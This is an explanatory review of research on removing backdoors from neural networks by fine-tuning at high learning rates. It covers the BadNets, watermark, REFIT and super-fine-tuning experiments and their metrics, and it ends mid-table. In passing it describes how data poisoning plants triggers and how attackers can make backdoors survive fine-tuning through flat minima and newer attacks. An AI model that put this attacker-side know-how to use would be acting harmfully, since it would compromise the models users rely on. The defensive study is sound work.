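# High-learning-rate fine-tuning as a defence against backdoors in neural networks

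## What is a backdoor, and what can fine-tuning on clean data change?

A neural network computes its output using many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets from examples. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, word or string that the attacker chose. On all other inputs, the network works as its user expects. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built an early example, a backdoored classifier of US traffic signs. It handled ordinary signs about as well as a network without a backdoor, but it labelled more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a sticker roughly the size of a Post-it note.

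Training a network is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it or download one that a stranger has already trained, which creates the risk of a backdoor. A user who suspects such a network can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples known to be harmless. High-rate fine-tuning is the same procedure with an unusually large learning rate, the number that scales every change to the weights.

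### A poisoned training set

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Suppose an attacker picks 5,000 of the training images at random, pastes the same small white square into the corner of each, and labels them all "aeroplane", whatever they show. The white square is the trigger and "aeroplane" is the target label. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples the attacker altered, is 10%.

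That is a lot of poisoned data. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests many attacks against many defences, used poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, or 50 to 5,000 images on CIFAR-10.

Someone then trains a network on the poisoned set as usual. The network learns to tell cats from trucks using the 45,000 untouched images. The other 5,000 have little in common except the square and the label, so the easy way to fit them is to treat the square as overriding evidence for "aeroplane". Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that looks only for the trigger, with a final layer in which the trigger detector can overrule the classifier. A real attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user has fixed the architecture, so one set of weights has to do both jobs. A defender who inspects the architecture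 will therefore find no extra part to remove.

Triggers can take many forms besides a white square. The Blended attack lays a faint pattern over the whole image, WaNet bends the image slightly and smoothly, and Input-Aware generates a different trigger for every image. In label-consistent attacks, the poisoned images keep their correct labels, so a person checking the labels would see nothing wrong. In a language model, the trigger is typically a word or phrase in the prompt, and the attacker may want the model to produce a particular piece of text instead of a class.

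### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. PreAct-ResNet18, an image network widely used in backdoor research, reached 93.65% on CIFAR-10 when Wu and colleagues trained it normally. The attacker wants the poisoned network to score close to that, since a careful user will test it on held-out images and reject it if it does badly.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. To calculate it for the example, take the 10,000 test images and set aside the 1,000 that really are aeroplanes, because calling an aeroplane an aeroplane tells nobody anything about the trigger. Paste the white square into the remaining 9,000. If the network labels 8,586 of them "aeroplane", then

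ASR = 8,586 / 9,000 = 0.954, or 95.4%.

The counts are hypothetical, but the result matches the ASR that *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) reports for the BadNets patch attack on CIFAR-10 before any defence.

Whether the real aeroplanes are included in the count matters most when ASR is low. Suppose a network has no backdoor, 93.65% clean accuracy, and errors spread evenly over the classes. It will mistake about 0.7% of the other images for aeroplanes, with or without the square, so its ASR is about 0.007. If the 1,000 aeroplanes are included, its ASR rises to about 0.10, because it classifies most of them correctly. An ASR of 0.10 on a ten-class dataset could therefore mean that the backdoor is completely gone, if the aeroplanes were included, or that it still works on one image in ten, if they were left out.

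The definitions in *BackdoorBench* imply that ASR excludes images from the target class. Wu and colleagues also measure robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their true class, and they state that ASR and robust accuracy can never add up to more than one. If the target class were "aeroplane" and ASR included it, a triggered aeroplane labelled "aeroplane" would count towards both measures and could push their sum above one. Robust accuracy also detects errors that ASR misses. A defence might stop the network from labelling a triggered cat "aeroplane" but leave it answering "frog", which lowers ASR even though the prediction is still wrong.

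### What the defender has

The defender in this research has full access to the trained network's weights and some clean data, meaning correctly labelled or benign examples that contain no trigger. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024) lists several ways to get this data, such as buying it from a trusted supplier, collecting it online or filtering a suspect dataset. The assumed amount varies considerably between papers. Wu and colleagues give their fine-tuning defences 5% of the training set (2,500 images for CIFAR-10), while Sha and colleagues use a clean version of the entire training set in their main experiments and smaller portions in a separate test.

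The defender knows neither the trigger nor the target label, and may not even know whether there is a backdoor. They therefore cannot do the calculation above, which requires adding the trigger to images and counting how many the network assigns to the target class. Of the two numbers, the defender can measure only clean accuracy, which a competent attacker will have kept high. Gu and colleagues noted that testing on a validation set cannot expose their own backdoor attack, because the set holds only clean images.

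Researchers who evaluate a defence have planted the backdoor themselves, so they can apply the trigger afterwards and report the ASR, but a real defender doesn't have this feedback when choosing a learning rate.

### The update rule and its schedules

Fine-tuning repeats one small operation. The computer takes a batch of clean examples and calculates the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. It then calculates the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Finally it moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

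new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is 0.2, one step of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001 changes the weight to 0.4998. At a learning rate of 0.1, the same gradient changes it to 0.48, a change a hundred times as large.

One application of the rule is a step, and one pass through all the training data is an epoch. *Cyclical Learning Rates for Training Neural Networks* (Smith, 2015) gives the example of CIFAR-10, where 50,000 training images in batches of 100 make an epoch 500 steps. A defender with 2,500 clean images and the same batch size gets 25 steps per epoch, so ten epochs of fine-tuning can mean very different amounts of training.

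A schedule sets the learning rate at each training step. A constant schedule keeps one value. A decaying schedule starts high and comes down, either in jumps or along a smooth curve such as part of a cosine wave. A cyclic schedule repeatedly raises the rate to a peak and lowers it again. In Smith's triangular version, the rate rises linearly from a minimum to a maximum and then falls linearly. In one of his CIFAR-10 runs, the rate rose from 0.001 to 0.006 over 2,000 steps and fell back over the next 2,000, completing the cycle in eight epochs.

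Smith wanted to speed up ordinary training and was not concerned with backdoors. Super-fine-tuning, a high-learning-rate defence that Sha and colleagues proposed in 2022, also repeatedly raises and lowers the rate linearly, but with a peak of 0.1 in the first phase.

The learning-rate schedule matters more as the rate goes up. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared constant and cosine-decaying schedules on an 8-billion-parameter language model. At the lowest rate tested, the constant schedule did slightly better. At the highest, thirty times larger, the constant runs became unstable and finished far worse than the decaying ones. The peak rate therefore doesn't describe a high-rate run well without the schedule.

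### When is a learning rate high?

No single number separates a high learning rate from a normal one. Sha and colleagues trained their backdoored image networks at a rate of 0.001, and they treat continuing at that rate as conventional fine-tuning. A rate of 0.1 is 100 times as high. Yet Smith gives 0.1 as the normal starting rate for training several well-known image networks from scratch. It is high here because the network has already finished training and would ordinarily need only small corrections.

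Learning rates are even harder to compare across optimisers. The rule above is plain gradient descent, where the size of a change depends on the learning rate and the size of the gradient. Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014), which is common for language models, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, then multiplies by the learning rate. This cancels out the scale of the gradient, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at most.

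Comparing raw learning rates across optimisers can be misleading. For example, if a weight has a steady gradient of 0.001, plain gradient descent at a rate of 0.1 moves it by 0.0001 per step. Adam at a rate of 0.0003 moves it by about 0.0003, three times as far, although its learning rate is more than 300 times smaller. In Smith's experiments on a single CIFAR-10 network with five optimisers, the upper end of the useful range of rates varied from 0.0003 for RMSprop to 0.1 for AdaDelta.

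For language models it also matters which numbers the training is allowed to change. Full-weight fine-tuning updates every weight of the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation and introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling factor, B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. For a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full-weight fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. With B and A only 16 wide, their "rank", LoRA adjusts about 131,000, less than 1% as many. B normally starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins.

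LoRA usually takes a larger learning rate than full-weight fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full-weight fine-tuning across 14 models. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) also has a tenfold gap, with rates of 0.00005 for LoRA and 0.000005 for full-weight fine-tuning, on a model that classifies prompts by safety. O'Neill and colleagues found a wider gap on language models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with rates of about 0.001 for LoRA and about 0.00003 for full-weight fine-tuning, both under AdamW, a variant of Adam.

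*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) argues that the best learning rate for LoRA depends on how the added matrices are initialised and scaled, and that under one configuration it may match the best rate for full fine-tuning.

According to O'Neill and colleagues' figures, a learning rate of 0.0003 is ten times the optimum for full-weight fine-tuning but less than a third of the optimum for LoRA. These are the best rates for learning the new task, and the best rate for removing a backdoor could be very different.

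### Training without the trigger

Wei and colleagues write down what a defender would ideally minimise:

clean loss − backdoor loss

The clean loss is the loss on clean examples. The backdoor loss is the loss on triggered examples with the attacker's target label treated as correct, so it is low while the backdoor works and high once it is gone. Minimising the clean loss minus the backdoor loss would keep the network accurate and push it away from the target label on triggered examples. But the defender can't calculate the backdoor loss without the trigger and the target label, and has neither, so fine-tuning on clean data minimises only the clean loss.

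In the CIFAR-10 example, fine-tuning on clean data means training the network on thousands of photographs without a white square. A network that labels every clean photograph correctly and every photograph with a square as an aeroplane makes no errors on this data. The training loss doesn't penalise its response to the square at any learning rate, because the square never appears. If the backdoor disappears, it does so as a side effect of updates computed from clean images, and it is not obvious why those updates should affect the backdoor.

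## What experiments showed that a larger learning rate removes image backdoors?

In 2018, two research groups fine-tuned backdoored networks on clean data, and both concluded that fine-tuning alone did not reliably remove backdoors. Any learning rate they reported was low. Other researchers later raised the rate and got the opposite result, first on watermarks and then on a wider set of image backdoors.

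### The early failures

In this literature, a watermark is a backdoor that a network's owner plants to identify copies. An owner who suspects that someone has copied the network can give the suspected copy the trigger images and check whether it returns the wrong labels that the original was trained to give. A thief who wants to remove the watermark without ruining the network has the same problem as a user who wants to remove an attacker's backdoor, so experiments on watermarks are also evidence about backdoors.

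Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, used 100 abstract images as triggers and assigned each one a random label. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 and added two trigger images to every batch. The trained network gave the assigned label to all 100 trigger images, while a network trained without them did so for only 7. The two networks had similar accuracy on ordinary test images, at 93.81% and 93.42% respectively. The first network had memorised these particular images, whereas a white square works as a trigger on any photograph.

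The group then tried to remove the watermark by fine-tuning either the last layer or all the layers, and repeated both after resetting the last layer to random weights. They assumed the thief had as much data as the owner and trained for as many epochs. When the owner had included the trigger images from the start of training, the watermark survived all four attempts almost intact. It was less robust when the owner had added it to an already trained network, and resetting the last layer and then updating all the layers sharply weakened it on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

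All this fine-tuning used the final learning rate of the original training. Adi and colleagues had started training at 0.1 and cut the rate tenfold every 20 epochs for 60 epochs, so the final rate was 0.001. That is a natural choice for preserving accuracy, but it is only a hundredth of the starting rate.

In the other early study, *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) looked for a defence by rebuilding three published backdoors and trying to remove them with fine-tuning alone and with fine-pruning. Fine-pruning first deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the rest of the network.

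| Network | Trigger | ASR before defence | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | A pair of sunglasses | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | A noise pattern | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | A Post-it note | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

The traffic-sign figures are not quite comparable with the others, because the attacker in that experiment wanted any wrong answer rather than a particular one. The ASR there therefore measures how much the trigger reduces accuracy.

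Liu and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning is not sufficient against a sophisticated attacker, and later papers often cite them for this. But in their own experiments, fine-tuning completely removed the face-recognition backdoor. They argued that it failed in other cases because clean inputs don't activate the neurons that carry the backdoor, so training on clean inputs doesn't change those neurons. They say fine-tuning uses a smaller learning rate than the original training because the final weights should be close to the starting ones, but they don't give the rate.

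They also pointed out that a defender could add random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. With enough noise, the network would forget the backdoor, because fine-tuning would amount to training from scratch. They left open how much noise that would take. A larger learning rate is another way to move the weights further from where the attacker left them.

### Doubling the rate until the watermark went

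Chen, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *REFIT*, suspected that the earlier attempts had failed because the learning rate was too small to change the weights much in a few epochs. To check, they repeated the watermark experiment of Adi and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, updating all the layers, and varied the learning rate. They began at 0.00001 and doubled the rate every 20 epochs. After n doublings, the rate is

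0.00001 × 2ⁿ

so it reaches about 0.0013 after seven doublings (140 epochs), 0.005 after nine (180 epochs) and 0.04 after twelve (240 epochs).

The network's behaviour hardly changed at learning rates near 0.001, the rate used in the earlier study. Changes became noticeable at about 0.005, but only a still larger rate reduced the watermark accuracy (the share of trigger images that get the planned label) to a low level. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern whether they fine-tuned on 20% of the training images or all of them.

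After each doubling of the learning rate, accuracy on ordinary images dipped and then recovered over the next 20 epochs, while watermark accuracy kept falling. The fine-tuning data contains ordinary images, which repair the damage to the main task, but no trigger images to repair the watermark.

The same network went through all these stages in turn, so the rates were not tested independently. It had already had 180 epochs of fine-tuning when the rate reached 0.005. Those epochs matter less than their number suggests, because the rates of all the earlier stages add up to slightly less than the current one (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511, against 512). They probably still contributed something, though, and 0.005 shouldn't be read as a threshold for other networks.

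For actual watermark removal, Chen and colleagues used a schedule that steadily lowered the learning rate, with no cycles. A starting rate of 0.05, 50 times the earlier value, worked fairly well everywhere, and they tuned it for each kind of watermark. On the CIFAR datasets, they multiplied the rate by 0.9 every 500 steps and stopped when training accuracy no longer improved, usually within 20 epochs. With 40,000 images in batches of 100, an epoch is 400 steps, so 20 epochs include 16 cuts, which lower the rate from 0.05 to about 0.009.

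They tested this on four kinds of watermark:

- a piece of text stamped on the image
- unrelated images, as in the earlier study
- ordinary training images with wrong labels
- images with small adversarial distortions, which are changes calculated to confuse a network.

Before fine-tuning, watermark accuracy was 100% in every case. The accuracy limit for counting a watermark as removed was based on how networks without the watermark score on the same images. On CIFAR-10 the limit was 20% for the first three kinds and 58% for the adversarial images, half of which keep labels that an unwatermarked network would give anyway.

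High-rate fine-tuning brought every watermark below its limit. With 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, it also slightly raised the accuracy of each of the four networks, from a range of 93.23% to 93.63% to a range of 93.52% to 93.95%. The earlier fine-tuning recipes left watermark accuracy above 95%. The networks' accuracy fell when the thief had much less data, so Chen and colleagues added two techniques to protect it.

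They also ran fine-pruning with their own learning-rate schedule. Across two architectures, two datasets and five amounts of data, pruning changed test accuracy by less than one percentage point. They concluded that pruning is unnecessary with the right schedule. This weakens the 2018 diagnosis, at least for watermarks on small images, because it suggests that fine-tuning needed a higher learning rate and that deleting neurons added little.

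Liu, Li and colleagues responded to a preprint of the work in *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (2020). They accepted that a large learning rate can remove a watermark, but objected that it can greatly reduce test accuracy, and that preventing this requires a carefully designed schedule that may not work in other cases. They proposed a removal method that needs no such schedule.

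There was also some theoretical support for a high initial rate. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that, when the loss is strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), enough fine-tuning on clean data always removes the backdoor. The fastest way is to start with a large rate and shrink it in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step number. A low rate would eventually reach the same point, so the proof only shows that a high initial rate is faster. The loss of a deep network doesn't have this shape, and the proof can't explain why a real network might settle with its trigger still working.

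### The super-fine-tuning schedule

Sha and colleagues tested the idea on actual backdoors in 2022. They say they are the first to show that carefully designed fine-tuning is enough to remove a backdoor while keeping the network useful. They don't cite Chen and colleagues, who had already reported much the same for watermarks.

Sha and colleagues alternated between large and small learning rates, on the premise that a large rate makes the network forget the trigger while a small one preserves its accuracy. The name "super-fine-tuning" comes from super-convergence, a 2018 result by Smith and Nicholay Topin, which they describe as showing that regular changes in the learning rate can help a network learn quickly. Sha and colleagues used the schedule to remove the trigger from a network that had already learned its task.

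The schedule has two phases:

1. For about ten epochs, the rate rises in a straight line from a base of 0.0003 to a peak of 0.1, falls back to 0.0003, and repeats.
2. For the remaining epochs, the rate keeps rising and falling from the same base, but the peak is only 0.001. This phase is meant to reduce overfitting.

Sha and colleagues set the "number of iterations" to 500 but don't say whether this is the length of a whole cycle or of the rise alone. The calculation below assumes 500 steps up and 500 steps down, because Smith's convention is to state the length of the rise, and their description of the learning rate increasing over "several iterations" and then dropping back fits that reading.

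With a batch size of 256, each epoch on the CIFAR-10 training set takes 196 steps, the last on a smaller batch, so the first phase lasts 1,960 steps. While the learning rate is rising, each step increases it by (0.1 − 0.0003) / 500, or about 0.0002.

| Step | Epochs completed | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 196 | 1.0 | 0.039 |
| 500 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 0.0003 |
| 1,500 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
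| 1,960 | 10.0 | 0.008 |

On this reading, the learning rate goes through almost exactly two cycles before the peak drops, and it doesn't reach the full 0.1 until the third epoch. If 500 steps were the whole cycle, there would be nearly four cycles, and the rate would be about 0.08 by the end of the first epoch. Someone reproducing a result from the first epoch or two would need to know which reading is right. The difference matters less over the full ten epochs, because the average rate is about 0.05 either way.

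The learning rate averages about 0.00065 in the second phase, below the 0.001 listed for the original training. Nearly all the training at unusually high rates happens in the first ten epochs.

### Which networks and attacks did the tests cover?

The main experiments all used PreAct-ResNet18, a 10% poisoning rate and one of five attacks: BadNets, Blended, Input-Aware, WaNet or LF. LF (low frequency) uses a trigger that gives poisoned images a frequency spectrum similar to that of clean ones, which makes the poisoned images harder for a filter to spot. Sha and colleagues compared super-fine-tuning with conventional fine-tuning, both of which updated every weight.

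They looked at three situations in which a user might receive a backdoored network, and the results differ a good deal between them.

A sixth attack, BadEncoder, targets encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers that summarise its content. A user downloads an encoder and adds a small classifier for their own task. BadEncoder trains the encoder to give any triggered image nearly the same summary as an image of the attacker's choice, so that the user's classifier will confuse the two. Sha and colleagues trained an encoder on CIFAR-10 and adapted it to STL-10, another ten-class photograph dataset. The ASR was 0.998 when they froze the encoder's weights and trained only the classifier, but 0.127 after one epoch of fine-tuning the whole model.

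Conventional fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.0003 was enough here, so a high rate was unnecessary. Users often fine-tune the whole model anyway to improve accuracy, so the defence requires no extra work from them. However, BadEncoder is a fairly fragile attack. In one pairing, with an encoder trained on STL-10 and a classifier for CIFAR-10, the ASR was only 0.002 even with the encoder frozen, so there was no working backdoor to remove. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) introduces a newer attack on vision encoders, which trains the backdoor together with the user's expected task to make the backdoor harder to erase by fine-tuning.

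One experiment adapts a backdoored classifier to a new task. The attacker poisons a CIFAR-100 classifier, and the user replaces its last layer and fine-tunes it on CIFAR-10 or on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs in 43 classes. The attacker's target label doesn't exist in the new task, so the attack success rate (ASR) measures whether the model tends to put triggered images in the same class, whichever class that is.

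For BadNets on CIFAR-10, conventional fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 0.945 to 0.378 in the first epoch. The ASR then levelled off at about 0.2 and was still 0.221 after 100 epochs. Super-fine-tuning reduced it to 0.096 within three epochs, about the rate expected from a ten-class network that ignores the trigger, with 93.6% clean accuracy.

Super-fine-tuning also gave higher accuracy on the new task. On CIFAR-10 with the Input-Aware attack, clean accuracy was 79.8% after one epoch and 93.7% after 100, compared with 67.8% and 89.8% for conventional fine-tuning. This is not so surprising, because the network is learning something new and a very low learning rate is probably a poor choice for that, with or without a backdoor.

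In the standalone setting, the backdoored classifier already does the user's task, and fine-tuning serves only to remove the backdoor. Earlier researchers had reported that conventional fine-tuning failed in this setting, and Sha and colleagues confirmed it. After 100 epochs of conventional fine-tuning, the Blended attack on CIFAR-10 still had an ASR of 0.978. Super-fine-tuning reduced it from 0.998 to about 0.08, with 93.7% clean accuracy. It lowered the ASR substantially for all five attacks, and in most cases clean accuracy didn't drop even after the first epoch.

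The attack went from working almost every time to working rarely, with an ASR of 0.08. Sha and colleagues consider this in line with how the network treats clean images. That is true if their ASR counts images from the target class, but their definition leaves this unclear. If it doesn't count them, 0.08 is still more than ten times what a network without a backdoor would score, so the backdoor may not be completely gone.

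For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the ASR starts at 0.954, but the paper gives three different values after super-fine-tuning (0.069, 0.073 and 0.009) without explaining the differences. The first two could be repeat runs. The third is roughly what a network with no backdoor would score if the test excluded the target class, so it could reflect a different way of counting, or a misprint. All three support the claim that the attack mostly stops working, but they differ too much for a precise comparison with another defence that scores, say, 0.03. A low ASR also measures only the network's current behaviour, and Sha and colleagues could restore the BadNets backdoor with two epochs of poisoned training.

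The standalone experiments favour the defender, who by default has a clean copy of the entire training set. Someone with that much clean data could avoid the backdoor by training a new network from scratch, but super-fine-tuning takes less computing time. Chen and colleagues had made a similar point about watermarks, arguing that a thief with a full training set has little reason to steal a network. Sha and colleagues also tested smaller portions of the training set, and the defence became less reliable at 10% of the data.

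Repeated training on the same images could also weaken privacy, because a network that memorises its training data can reveal who or what was in it. Sha and colleagues tested this with membership inference, in which an attacker guesses from the network's outputs whether a given image was in the training set. For the BadNets network on CIFAR-10, the attacker's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 56.9% after super-fine-tuning, where random guessing would give 50%. The researchers had expected the risk to rise, and they suspect that the procedure reduced overfitting.

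### Constant rates

Super-fine-tuning differs from conventional fine-tuning in both the size of the learning rate and the shape of the schedule. To isolate the effect of size, Sha and colleagues also ran standalone fine-tuning at several constant rates.

At a learning rate of 0.0001, the attack success rate stayed high even after 100 epochs of fine-tuning. At 0.001, the network gradually stopped responding to the trigger over the 100 epochs, and at 0.1 the backdoor was gone within one epoch. The higher rates also reduced accuracy on clean images more than the smaller ones did.

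A constant learning rate of 0.1 works without any cycles, which is the paper's most direct evidence that the size of the rate is what removes the backdoor. The cycles and the gentler second phase restore accuracy. The decaying schedule of Chen and colleagues also suggests that the size of the rate matters, because it removed its targets without ever raising the rate.

However, the sweep raises doubt about which learning rate the paper's baseline used. The training setup lists the original rate as 0.001, and conventional fine-tuning is supposed to use the same rate. In the discussion of the sweep, though, 0.0001 is the original rate and 0.001 is an increase. If conventional fine-tuning ran at 0.001, it is odd that Blended was still at 0.978 after 100 epochs, since the sweep shows networks gradually forgetting triggers at that rate. Blended might be harder to remove than the backdoors in the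 sweep, or the conventional runs might have used 0.0001.

In the second case, the peak of 0.1 is a thousand times the conventional rate rather than a hundred, and the baseline is weaker than it looks. A user who fine-tuned at 0.001 for 100 epochs might then have done much better than the headline comparison suggests. The main finding holds in either case, because 0.1 takes effect within an epoch and the lower rates do not.

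The two sets of experiments don't share a learning-rate threshold. At about 0.001, Chen and colleagues saw almost no effect over a 20-epoch stage (10,000 steps on the full training set). Sha and colleagues saw gradual forgetting at 0.001 over 100 epochs, or 19,600 steps at their batch size. They trained for about twice as many steps, and their triggers were patterns rather than memorised images. Either difference could matter, and the amount of data and the choice of layers probably matter too. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), fine-tuning only the fully connected layers at 0.01 on about 500 CIFAR-10 images left a newer backdoor with an ASR above 99% in two of three architectures.

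### Against six other defences

Sha and colleagues compared super-fine-tuning with six existing defences in the standalone setting. Three of them start from the poisoned training data:

- Activation Clustering looks for poisoned examples by comparing the network's internal activity on different inputs.
- Spectral Signatures looks for a statistical trace that poisoned examples leave in the network's features, then retrains without them.
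- Anti-Backdoor Learning exploits the fact that networks tend to learn poisoned examples unusually fast. It isolates those examples and trains the network to break their link with the target label.

The other three methods, fine-pruning, Neural Attention Distillation and Neural Cleanse, repair a network after it has been trained. Neural Attention Distillation fine-tunes the network under the guidance of a second, clean "teacher" network. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that would make the network assign images to each class. If one of these changes is suspiciously small, Neural Cleanse treats it as the trigger and trains the network to ignore it.

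Super-fine-tuning generally had the lowest ASR and the highest clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Anti-Backdoor Learning left BadNets with an ASR of 0.896. Neural Cleanse was the only other defence that removed Blended, but it failed to detect Input-Aware, LF and WaNet. On CIFAR-100, Activation Clustering failed to remove BadNets and cut clean accuracy from 67.2% to 58.2%.

These differences are large, but the comparison was uneven, because finding poisoned examples in a contaminated dataset is harder than starting with a fully clean copy of it. The comparison with fine-pruning has another weakness. Sha and colleagues ran the rival defences through the *BackdoorBench* code and don't report giving fine-pruning the higher learning rate. When Chen and colleagues gave fine-pruning their own schedule, it performed about as well as fine-tuning alone. The results therefore support the full super-fine-tuning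 method over these defences as usually run, but provide little evidence about whether the defences would still lag behind with a better learning rate.

Super-fine-tuning also used the least GPU time of the seven. For BadNets on CIFAR-100, it took 0.147 GPU hours (about 9 minutes on one of the server's graphics processors), while Neural Cleanse took 0.997 (about an hour).

The more detailed timings are inconsistent. Sha and colleagues report 0.089 GPU hours for three epochs of super-fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and 0.617 for 100 epochs of conventional fine-tuning. Super-fine-tuning therefore took 0.030 hours per epoch and conventional fine-tuning 0.006, although changing the learning rate adds almost no computation. At the conventional speed, 0.089 hours would be enough for about 14 epochs, so the figure may cover more than three. Even 14 epochs would take only about five minutes and would be a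 small fraction of the 200 epochs used to train the original network.

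## Why does a small learning rate leave the trigger working when a large one does not?

A backdoored network has usually finished training, so it already classifies most clean images correctly and with high confidence, which leaves fine-tuning little to correct. Classifiers normally use cross-entropy loss, whose gradient for each image is roughly proportional to the gap between 1 and the predicted probability of the correct class. If the network gives a photograph of a cat a 0.5 probability of being a cat, the gap is 0.5. At a probability of 0.999, the gap is 0.001 and the gradient is about 500 times smaller. With a small learning rate, such a gradient hardly changes the weights.

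The weights behind the backdoor may change even less. The 2018 fine-pruning study argued that the neurons carrying a backdoor stay inactive on clean inputs. In most image networks, a neuron whose output is zero passes no gradient back, so a clean image can't change the weights that feed into it. Because a zero gradient stays zero at any learning rate, a larger rate has to work indirectly, for example by changing earlier layers until the inactive neurons receive different inputs, or by changing weights that clean and triggered images share.

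A learning rate that is too low can also cause defences that include a fine-tuning step to fail. Neural Attention Distillation, for example, needs a fine-tuned teacher network. *TARE* (2026), a study of the drawbacks of backdoor defences, tested this method on 14 backdoored networks. It removed the backdoor from none of them when the teacher was fine-tuned at a rate that left the backdoor intact, and from 13 when the teacher no longer had the backdoor.

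Researchers have offered three explanations for why a large learning rate disables the trigger. It may move the weights further from where the attacker left them, push the network out of a steep-sided minimum, or make the network forget whatever the clean data doesn't reinforce. The explanations overlap, and several of the results below fit more than one.

### Distance from the starting weights

Distance was the explanation that Chen and colleagues had in mind when they raised the rate. Wei and colleagues later looked at what happens to a backdoor as the weights move away from their starting point. They used PreAct-ResNet18 networks with four backdoors: BadNets, WaNet, Input-Aware and SSBA, which makes a separate trigger for each image. They fine-tuned each network conventionally on all the clean data they had, so a shortage of data couldn't explain a failure. Then they drew a straight line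 from the starting weights through the fine-tuned ones:

weights at t = starting weights + t × (fine-tuned weights − starting weights)

At t = 0 the network is the one the attacker supplied, and at t = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. At t = 2 every weight has moved twice as far as fine-tuning moved it. For example, if fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, the weight is 0.53 at t = 1.5 and 0.54 at t = 2. The researchers set the weights to each point on the line and measured the losses, without any further training.

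Between t = 0 and t = 1, the clean loss fell but the backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except BadNets, so conventional fine-tuning improved the network at its normal task but left most of the triggers working. Slightly beyond t = 1, the backdoor loss rose substantially and the attack success rate dropped, with little harm to the clean loss. Fine-tuning had therefore moved the weights in a useful direction, but not far enough.

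This is good evidence that distance matters, because nothing else varies along the line. It is less direct evidence about high learning rates. A high-rate run takes large, noisy steps and recalculates the gradient after each one, so there is no reason to expect it to follow the line that a low-rate run started.

Wei and colleagues explain the rise with a second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a loss near a point by its slope and curvature there. They assume that the starting weights are a minimum of the backdoor loss. The slope is then zero and only the curvature remains:

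rise in backdoor loss ≈ ½ t² × dᵀHd

Here d is the vector of changes that fine-tuning made to the weights, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the backdoor loss at the starting weights. dᵀHd measures how strongly the loss curves upwards in the direction of d. The rise in loss is proportional to t², so doubling t quadruples it. If the backdoor loss were 0.05 higher at t = 1, it would be about 0.11 higher at t = 1.5 and 0.20 higher at t = 2.

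The argument has some gaps. The attacker trained the network on a mixture of clean and poisoned images, so training minimised the sum of a clean loss and a backdoor loss. At the minimum of that sum, the two slopes cancel out, but neither has to be zero. This is probably a minor problem in practice, because if the trigger works almost every time, the backdoor loss is near its lowest possible value, where its slope is small.

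Flat directions are a bigger problem. Wei and colleagues write that the loss curves upwards in every direction around a minimum, but the condition they rely on also allows zero curvature. Along a flat direction, dᵀHd is zero, so the approximation predicts no rise in loss however far the weights move. Wei and colleagues note, for example, that scaling up a fully connected layer can move its weights a long way with almost no effect on which class the network picks, so the backdoor survives. Their defence, which rewards distance from the starting weights while keeping the clean loss low, therefore has to fix the overall size of the weights.

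The same expansion applies to the clean loss, which also rises as the weights move away from a minimum. A direction is useful to the defender if the backdoor loss curves upwards along it and the clean loss doesn't. The line in the experiment had this property because it came from fine-tuning to reduce the clean loss.

If curvature determines how quickly a backdoor fails, an attacker could protect the backdoor by planting it in a flat region. Wei and colleagues tried this with sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network towards weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. The perturbation budget sets the size of those changes, and a larger budget should give a flatter minimum. The table gives the ASR after conventional fine-tuning for these attacks and their ordinary versions.

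| Attack | Ordinary backdoor | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.5% | 26.3% | 33.0% | 71.2% |
| Blended | 96.1% | 71.8% | 83.4% | 82.2% |
| WaNet | 17.1% | 15.9% | 18.5% | 21.4% |

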